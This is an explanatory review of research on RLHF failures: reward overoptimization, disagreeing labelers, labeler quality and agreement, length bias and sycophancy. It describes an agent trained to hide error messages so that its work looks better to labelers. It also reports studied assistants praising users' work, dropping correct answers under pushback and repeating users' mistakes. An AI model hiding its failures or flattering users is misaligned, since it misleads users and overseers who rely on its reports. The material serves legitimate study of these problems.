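Huang, Zhan and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries. GPT-4o judged how often the results beat a baseline.

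| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did about equally well at the usual setting (first row). χPO was much less sensitive to a poor choice of β, but it still got worse with longer training at a β of 0.05. It reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, at least in this one small experiment.

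### One reward for people who disagree

No KL penalty can recover information that the reward leaves out. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when labelers want different things, a single reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another chosen at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can fit any pattern.

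They describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to the others. Including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. If it were worth only 1 point to low-income students, including it would lower the average by 0.6 points, but the comparisons would be the same. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly, so no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from them.

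Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. With votes split 80–20 against mentioning grants, an answer that mentions them gets a reward 1.39 points lower than one that doesn't. If the reference model mentions grants half of the time, the best policy at a β of 1 mentions them 20% of the time, which matches the votes. At a β of 0.05, it mentions them in about one in a trillion answers.

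Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in Anthropic's comparisons, where some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range reduced that model's rate from 32% to 13% without making it worse at judging helpfulness. They tested only reward models, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

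Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower limit on how badly a single reward serves a group. The limit rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the labels shrinks. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network. The result predicts the direction of the effect but cannot give its size for a real model.

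Their experiment, in which GPT-4 simulated two groups of labelers, found an effect in the same direction. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed grouping labelers by their choices, training a reward model for each group and repeatedly updating the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. In a test where most labelers wanted positive movie reviews and a minority wanted short ones, ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. These two preferences are compatible, but if two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, the method can only choose a compromise. Real labelers also may not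 fall into a few clear groups, and how much they disagree has to be measured.

### Labelers who see only part of what happened

Even labelers who agree completely can reward the wrong behavior if they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) assumes that a labeler sees part of the events, forms a belief about the rest and judges the expected result. Under that assumption, standard RLHF trains the policy to maximize how good its behavior looks to the labeler.

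Suppose an AI agent tries to install software and succeeds half of the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error message −5, a failure with a hidden error message −6, and doing nothing 0. The labeler sees only a log. When the log is empty, the labeler thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it did nothing.

| Behavior | True average | Average as judged |
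|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. It would train the agent to show them only if the labeler suspected that more than 83% of empty logs hid an error.

Lang and colleagues proved that when the best-looking policy differs from the truly best one, it must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, labelers overestimate the results more than they would with the truly best policy. In overjustification, the policy sacrifices real value to stop labelers from underestimating it, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants to read. The proof follows from

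apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is truly best. This is possible only if its value is overestimated more, or underestimated less, than that of the truly best policy.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the labeler, that labelers' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of their expectations, and that training reaches the optimum. Real labelers are less consistent, and they may grow suspicious as they learn a model's habits. The problem disappears if a labeler knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. The theorem predicts what kind of fault will appear when the policy that looks best to labelers isn't actually the best, but not how often this happens or how much harm results. Lang and colleagues confirmed most of the predicted changes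 in behavior, but only in toy problems like this one. Experiments with misled human evaluators provide more direct evidence.

Modeling what labelers can see helps only partly. In the installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show whether people value the two cases differently. When Lang and colleagues built the labeler's beliefs into reward learning, the agent found the best policy in three of four toy cases, one of them by luck. Showing labelers more of what happened addresses the cause directly, as OpenAI did when it added depth cues for the robot hand.

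## What studies of labelers and preference data found

Ziegler and colleagues named data quality, meaning the quality of the labels, as the main limit on their results. A policy can only become as good as the judgments behind its reward model, so OpenAI's next project put much of its effort into its labelers.

Researchers usually check labels by measuring the agreement rate, which is how often two people prefer the same output. A low rate may mean that labelers are careless or that they want different things. A high rate doesn't prove the labels are right, because people can agree on a mistake.

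### Agreement in 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues checked their labels after the experiments had finished. Two of the researchers answered a sample of 100 comparisons that five labelers had each answered. Each person chose the best of four outputs, so random choices would agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% in Stiennon and colleagues' project, where people chose between two summaries. The raw agreement rates from the two projects therefore can't be compared directly.

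A rough adjustment is to ask how far a rate gets from chance toward perfect agreement:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Project | Who agreed | Options | Agreement | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful writing | Labelers with each other | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| | Labelers with researchers | 4 | 44% | 25% |
| | Researchers with each other | 4 | 62% | 49% |
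| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labelers with each other | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| | Labelers with researchers | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| | Researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labelers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 46% |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, which contradicts the table in its appendix. The figures here follow the appendix.)

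The researchers' adjusted agreement with each other hardly changed between the two projects, but their agreement with labelers on Reddit summaries rose from 17% to 54%. The adjustment is crude, since picking the best of four often means choosing between two good outputs that are hard to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons where someone had no preference, which raises the rate. But these differences also affected the researchers' agreement with each other, so they probably don't explain most of the labelers' improvement.

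In 2019, labelers agreed with each other about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers. Many labelers may have been following a shared rule that the researchers didn't use, such as favoring summaries that copied the post. But the gap is only 8 points, and the researchers' figures have a standard error of 5 points, so this is weak evidence at most.

### How OpenAI trained its labelers

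For the 2019 experiments, OpenAI sent the labeling company a short description of each task and 50 to 100 worked examples, and left the rest to the company. The description for Reddit summaries listed three signs of a good summary and one of a bad one.

Stiennon and colleagues hired their own labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and built their own website for the work. Their procedure became stricter over time, but it generally went like this:

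1. The researchers did many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed their disagreements, and only then wrote instructions for everyone else.
2. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or agreed too rarely with the researchers did not continue.
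3. In the main task, labelers read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.
4. About 10% to 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and showed labelers the cases where they had disagreed with others.
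5. From time to time, the researchers labeled a batch again to check each person against their own choices. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

Writing down an interpretation of a summary before reading the post helps because a reader who already knows the story fills in gaps without noticing. For example, "she told her she was leaving" seems clear to someone who has read the post, but not to the summary's intended reader.

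Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with the researchers by video. They earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to hurry, although the training set a minimum speed.

The researchers also worried that labelers' standards would drift over the months. To check, they included comparisons between the same supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Because the summaries always came from these two sources, a change in how often labelers chose the model's would have meant that their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

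Nobody tested the steps separately, so it isn't known whether the training, the interpretations or the firing accounted for most of the effect. Supervising people this closely is also expensive, and a laboratory that needs a million comparisons can't easily hold video calls with everyone who produces them.

The procedure teaches labelers to judge as the researchers do. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this by defining a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". Of the 21 labelers who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The 77% agreement rate between labelers and researchers doesn't measure whether Reddit users would have chosen the same summaries.

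### What the instructions put first

Labelers who understand a task perfectly still need to know which quality matters most when two outputs have different faults. Ziegler and colleagues found this hard themselves. One summary might be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything and gets a name wrong. They gave labelers no ranking of the criteria. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities and told labelers to give more weight to those at the top:

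- essence (whether the summary represents the post well)
- clarity
- accuracy
- purpose
- conciseness
- style

They added that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, and that labelers would learn how through practice and feedback. The written instructions therefore contain only part of the standard, and anyone repeating the work would also need the researchers' feedback to labelers.

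For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave much less direction. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmless, which keeps the researchers' taste out of the labels but makes the labels less uniform. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, but only about 63% between researchers and crowdworkers in Anthropic's project. Adjusted for chance agreement between two options, these rates are 45% and 26%. The gap can't be attributed to the instructions alone, because open-ended conversations with an assistant differ from InstructGPT's prompts and the two rates compare different groups of people.

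Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also doubted that crowdworkers should be selected for their agreement with researchers. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) point out in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the group found this agreement to be a poor predictor of the quality of a crowdworker's conversations with the model.

For Llama 2's two reward models, Touvron and colleagues collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different instructions for each, so labelers never had to decide whether a rude but useful answer was better than a polite refusal. They measured the reliability of their human evaluations with a statistic that corrects for chance, so those figures can't be compared directly with the raw agreement rates above.

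### What votes and discussion can remove

Labelers agree much less often when the two outputs are similar. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. Labels are therefore noisiest for the comparisons that matter most for RLHF, those between outputs of an already good policy. Anthropic similarly found that crowdworkers' choices became harder to predict as its assistants improved.

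Combining several labelers' judgments removes some of the noise. In the 2020 project, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labelers on each comparison raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each person finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

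p² + (1 − p)²

If labelers err independently and each is right with the same probability p, an agreement rate of 72% implies that p is about 83%. A majority of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time and agree with a fourth 78% of the time, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

Voting data alone can't show whether the disagreements were mostly mistakes or differences in preference. The same calculation applies if nobody makes a mistake and 83% of people prefer one summary while 17% prefer the other. Taking the majority of three votes would still make the label more predictable, but it would do so by leaving out the minority's preference.

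The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed a comparison, which is better evidence that some disagreements came from mistakes rather than taste. A colleague could point out a wrong name that someone had missed or a post they had misread, but discussion should not remove a difference in taste. Some of the rise may still be politeness, since colleagues who want to finish a discussion often give way.

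OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, because labeling one comparison three times cost as much as labeling three different comparisons once. Errors in these labels limit how high a reward model can score when tested against them. If single labels are right 83% of the time, a perfect reward model would match only 83% of them, so a model that matches 70% is closer to perfect than it looks.

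### Dropping weak labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried two ways of leaving out less reliable labels, and neither improved the reward model. They worked out how confident each labeler had to be before their choices could be expected to match the researchers' 80% of the time, and left out labels below that threshold. They also tried leaving out every labeler with a poor agreement rate. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones did, but it was still better to keep them.

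A label that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits of information about the right answer, while one that is right 65% of the time carries 0.07 bits, about a quarter as much. The noisier label is still informative, so discarding it helps only if the training method can't handle the noise.

Gooding and Mansoor, at Google, chose training data by how much labelers had agreed. They drew on comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published, some of which had many votes. In one, 22 people preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, two summaries of a question about a road trip got 11 votes each.

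Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as the original data, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with the original spread of agreement produced the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. The set with the lowest agreement produced clearly the least accurate one.

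They also compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
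| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model learned to recognize factual errors from the high-agreement data, perhaps because people tend to agree when a summary is plainly wrong. It learned less about which points belong in a summary, which reasonable people disagree about. So a developer who keeps only the comparisons that everyone agrees on may get a reward model that detects obvious faults and little else.

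The study used one training set of each kind, with only 2,000 comparisons in each, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The random set did nearly as well as any other on most measures and did best on fluency. But the study helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing from filtering, since the labels they removed probably came mostly from the close comparisons from which a model learns finer distinctions.

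### Correcting labels instead

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports a more encouraging result on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published comparisons. The group trained ten reward models and used their scores to check the existing labels. It treated a label as suspect if the models, on average, scored the rejected answer higher. It then flipped or softened the suspect labels.

Softening a label means training toward a probability below 100%. With a target of 90%, the loss for a comparison becomes

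loss = −0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

where d is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The ordinary loss keeps falling as d grows, so a wrong label keeps pulling the scores further apart. The softened loss is lowest when d is log 9, or 2.2, and a bigger gap makes it worse. A wrong label therefore does limited damage.

The result conflicts with Stiennon and colleagues' experience less than it seems to. They dropped labels that were weak but still right more often than not, which lost information, whereas the later group looked for labels that were probably wrong. If a group of labels is right only 30% of the time, dropping them discards 0.12 bits per label, while flipping them makes them right 70% of the time. Judging by the agreement rates, Anthropic's labels also had more errors to find, because its crowdworkers had far less training than OpenAI's labelers.

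A more troubling difference is how the two groups measured success. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on human choices. In the 2024 study, the gains appeared when GPT-4 had labeled the test comparisons or judged the policies' outputs, but on the original human labels, the uncorrected reward model scored higher than the corrected one.

The corrected reward model's lower score has two possible explanations. The test labels presumably contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a reward model that has learned those errors scores higher by repeating them. In that case, the lower score is a good sign. Alternatively, the corrections may have moved the reward model away from the crowdworkers' preferences and toward GPT-4's. A test set that several trained people had labeled carefully, with time to discuss their disagreements, could show which explanation is right.

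Voting also has a weakness that no test set would fix, because the ten reward models learn from the labels they are supposed to check. They can only find labels that break the general pattern. Like the ensembles described earlier, they pick up any bad habit that most labelers share, and they may then flip the labels of the few people who don't have it. Because HH-RLHF mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, a crowdworker who followed one standard correctly can look mistaken by the other. Minority preferences can look like errors for the same reason. Flipping such labels helps if the goal is one consistent reward, but it destroys data about what people prefer.

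### Ratings and rankings

The form of the question also affects the label. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons. Two good labelers could put outputs in the same order but use different parts of the scale, so the scores needed rescaling. If most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, a lazy labeler could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those scores. The ratings also drifted during training because labelers raised their standards as they got used to better outputs.

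In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether rating answers and comparing them yield the same preferences. They generated answers with Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4.

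The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs of answers, but most of the disagreements were between a tie and a winner. These made up about 45% of the pairs and are bound to be common on a seven-point scale. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs.

Even so, the ratings and comparisons match poorly. Ratings unrelated to the comparisons would still match them 33% of the time if they produced the same number of ties and wins. In pairs where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

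Some of this inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people, because at least some of the ratings and comparisons came from different people. On a separate set of comparisons, a fourth person matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. But disagreement between people can't explain the inconsistency of GPT-3.5, which gave both ratings and comparisons on 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and comparisons agreed only 42% of the time, hardly more often than the human ones did.

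Bansal and colleagues found that inconsistent results were more common when the two answers were close in quality. Seeing an answer next to another one also affects which of its qualities people notice. In one case, people comparing two answers told the researchers they chose the denser one because the other was dull, while those rating the answers one at a time said they marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

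The choice of method can also determine which model wins. The group trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the chosen answers against those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
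|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on ratings, but only if the judges also make comparisons. Most RLHF studies use comparisons for both training and evaluation. Some of the improvement they report may therefore come from using the same format for both, and users might not notice it because they normally see one answer at a time.

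### Audits of public datasets

Few developers can afford to collect their own labels, so most open models learn from a handful of public datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. The study used a language model to grade the prompts and a reward model, FsfairX, to score both answers in every pair.

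FsfairX scored the preferred answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs. The researchers concluded that many preferences were arbitrary or wrong, or concerned nearly identical answers. Agreement was higher in the code dataset, possibly because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

FsfairX makes mistakes too, so the audit doesn't show that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. By the formula used earlier, two independent judges who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of pairs. The labels could therefore be about as good as those of OpenAI's trained labelers and still produce this result. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, but people would have to reread the disputed pairs to find out whether the labels or the models were right.

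Djuhera and colleagues also used DPO with the same settings to train two models on each dataset. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show that consistent labels alone do not ensure improvement across tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs had the most consistent labels and raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7. But the model's score on a science test fell from 55.0 to 45.1, and its average over all 14 tests rose only from 50.1 to 50.2. TuluDPO, which had noisier labels but a wider range of tasks, raised the average to 54.0.

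The group then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best parts of all five. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but models trained on it did better on the main tests. Filtering had failed for Stiennon and colleagues. It may have worked here because the group had a much larger pool to choose from and also selected for good prompts and a useful range of tasks. Filtering by prompt quality alone, or by the reward model's scores alone, did not give good enough results. Most of the tests have fixed right answers, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the model in conversation.

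### Mistakes that labelers share

So far, a label has counted as wrong when it differs from other labels. Careful procedures reduce these errors, so label noise counts as reduced under the definitions used for the other failures. But agreement also rises when nearly all labelers make the same mistake. For example, the evaluators who wrongly thought the robot hand had grasped the object could have agreed perfectly.

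Confident wording can mislead labelers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and labelers were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. Neither adding labelers nor filtering by agreement would correct this, because labelers are likely to be misled in the same direction.

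Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier studies that found a similar gap between crowdworkers and experts in rating summaries. The crowdworkers' ratings did not correlate with the experts', so Gooding and Mansoor used only the expert ratings in their own tests. In one of those studies, even the experts' ratings became reliable only after the experts met to discuss them.

Labelers may also pass the work to a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that a large share of the crowdworkers hired to summarize medical abstracts had used one. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so the rate among RLHF labelers could be quite different.

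Agreement rates would be a poor way to catch a labeler who secretly copied a model's answers. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three people on 60.5% of comparisons, almost as often as a fourth person did. Its ratings differed from those of the three people by 0.9 points on average, compared with 1.08 points for the fourth person's. Other rating patterns might have revealed the copying, since GPT-3.5 called far more pairs equal than people did and gave its top rating to fewer than 5% of answers, while people gave theirs freely.

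If many labelers consulted a language model, the reward model would learn that model's preferences from data presented as human. The labels might even look less noisy, because labelers who consulted the same model would tend to make the same choices.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, instead of asking which summary is better. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault can often still agree that each has found a real one, which makes careless work easier to spot. Researchers can also check the descriptions and corrections against the source. When a labeler only chooses between two outputs, researchers can't tell whether the labeler missed a false statement or noticed it and chose that output anyway.

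## What tests of trained models found: length, flattery and persuasive errors

Labelers' shared mistakes affect users only if training passes them on to the policy. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing models before and after RLHF, and by looking for the same bias in the preference data, the reward model and the finished assistant. The clearest comparisons change only the preference training. Many studies instead compare a pretrained base model with a released assistant, and those two also differ in supervised fine-tuning.

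### How much of the improvement was length

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. It did so 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model therefore exaggerated people's existing tendency to favor longer summaries.

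The policies learned to write longer summaries than the human-written ones. To separate length from quality, the group fitted a formula to its comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B))

Here s is a score for whoever wrote the summary, and c measures the effect of length. Setting the last term to 0 estimates the result at equal lengths. With invented values of 1 for c and 25% for A's extra length, a win rate of 70% would fall to 65%. The real correction was also about 5 points, and the largest policy still beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

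This correction may remove some real quality, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. The task also limited summaries to 48 tokens, so the policy had far less room than a chat assistant has to gain reward by writing more.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgments of answers to questions; StackExchange, which uses readers' votes on technical answers; and RLCD, which has conversations in which a language model wrote one answer to be better than the other. The researchers sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

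Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises by 0.6, even though answers of the same length score no better than before. The table shows how much of the measured reward gain remained after removing this effect, and how often each method's answers beat the supervised model's.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
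|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with a learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward was highest at a target length and fell as an answer got longer or shorter. It did as well as the learned reward models, even though it contained no information about helpfulness. Length can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and did better than the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, which averaged 141. Without a KL penalty, the length-only policy's win rate also fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggested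 that the penalty discourages padding such as repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more.

The simulated annotators that judged these comparisons were built from OpenAI models and may themselves favor longer answers. The 2% figure is also uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Whatever the exact share, a win rate against a supervised model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people want.

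### What the fixes for length left behind

The preference data were only mildly biased toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on StackExchange and 63% on RLCD. Yet the reward models' scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through training and found that the reward models stayed unsure about most of them. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and it can dominate the scores when the other patterns in the data are hard to learn.

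The group then tried to remove the bias at different points in the pipeline. The table shows average token counts and win rates against standard PPO, where 50% means equally good.

| Training | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
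| Penalty for length | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Comparisons balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Extra pairs with an off-topic answer | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

Balancing means dropping comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. It worked very well on StackExchange, where the answers became better, and shorter than the supervised model's. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Penalizing length during PPO often stopped the reward from rising, which suggests that the policy had found few ways to raise it other than writing longer answers.

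Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *ODIN* (2024), a reward model with two output layers. Training pushes one to track length and the other to ignore it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. The method can't distinguish padding from useful detail, and developers have to know about a bias before they can give it its own output. Evaluators can instead use regression to correct results for length, as Stiennon and colleagues did and as the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval began doing in 2024. This lowers the scores of long-winded models but doesn't change how they write.

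Length bias therefore counts as reduced. Several methods weaken it, but none of those that Singhal and colleagues tested worked on all three datasets.

### From flattering assistants to the reward model

Sycophancy is harder to remove by adjusting a score, because deciding whether an answer flatters the user often requires knowing the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found four forms of it:

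- **Feedback:** the assistants praised an argument, poem or math solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- **Giving in:** when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", assistants often abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.
- **Answers:** a user's tentative wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust.
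- **Mimicry:** when users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback caused the behavior. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public data. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to predict from those differences which answer people chose. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

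Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors that a response would win a comparison, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis depends on GPT-4's descriptions, and the exact ranking of the features changed with the setup. Still, it shows that labelers rewarded agreement in data that nobody had designed to produce flattery.

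The group next optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 samples (at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence) reduced mimicry and agreement with wrong answers, but reinforcement learning increased mimicry and biased feedback. The model showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

These mixed results are evidence against the idea that more optimization always means more flattery. Still, the reward model could have done better, since it selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored.

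A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and the researchers had picked each flattering answer from 4,096 samples to make it convincing. The experiment therefore shows how judgment fails against very persuasive arguments, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet them.

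The Claude 2 reward model had also learned from AI judgments about harmlessness, so even these tests don't isolate human feedback.

### Which stage of training adds sycophancy

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five open families, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. For some families, they could test the base, supervised, DPO and released models separately.

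They distinguished how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. Suppose a base model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 point in log-odds. A claim that moves the model by 1.5 points changes its answer. If later training raises the lead to 6 points, the same claim could move the model by 4 points without changing its answer. A test that only counts changed answers would rate the later model as less sycophantic, even though the claim moves it more.

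Measured this way, every base model already showed deference to claims in the prompt. A professor's opinion influenced the base models more than a stranger's, when the stranger was described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released version on four datasets, and the two versions agreed in direction in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect came from naming an option. The statement "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much influence as a professor's endorsement of B.

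When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version changed its answers more often. Released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where their confidence had been lowest, and between 6% and 52% on the fifth of questions where it had been highest.

The trained models adopted a specific wrong answer on 61% to 100% of questions when the user suggested it in the second turn, but on 12% to 52% when the suggestion came before the question.

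Preference training doesn't fully explain the habit of giving in, because models already showed it after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave in most and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Supervised data can include answers written by other chat models, so a model might also learn the habit by imitation. However, Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Blank, Ying and colleagues in which giving in grew mainly during preference training.

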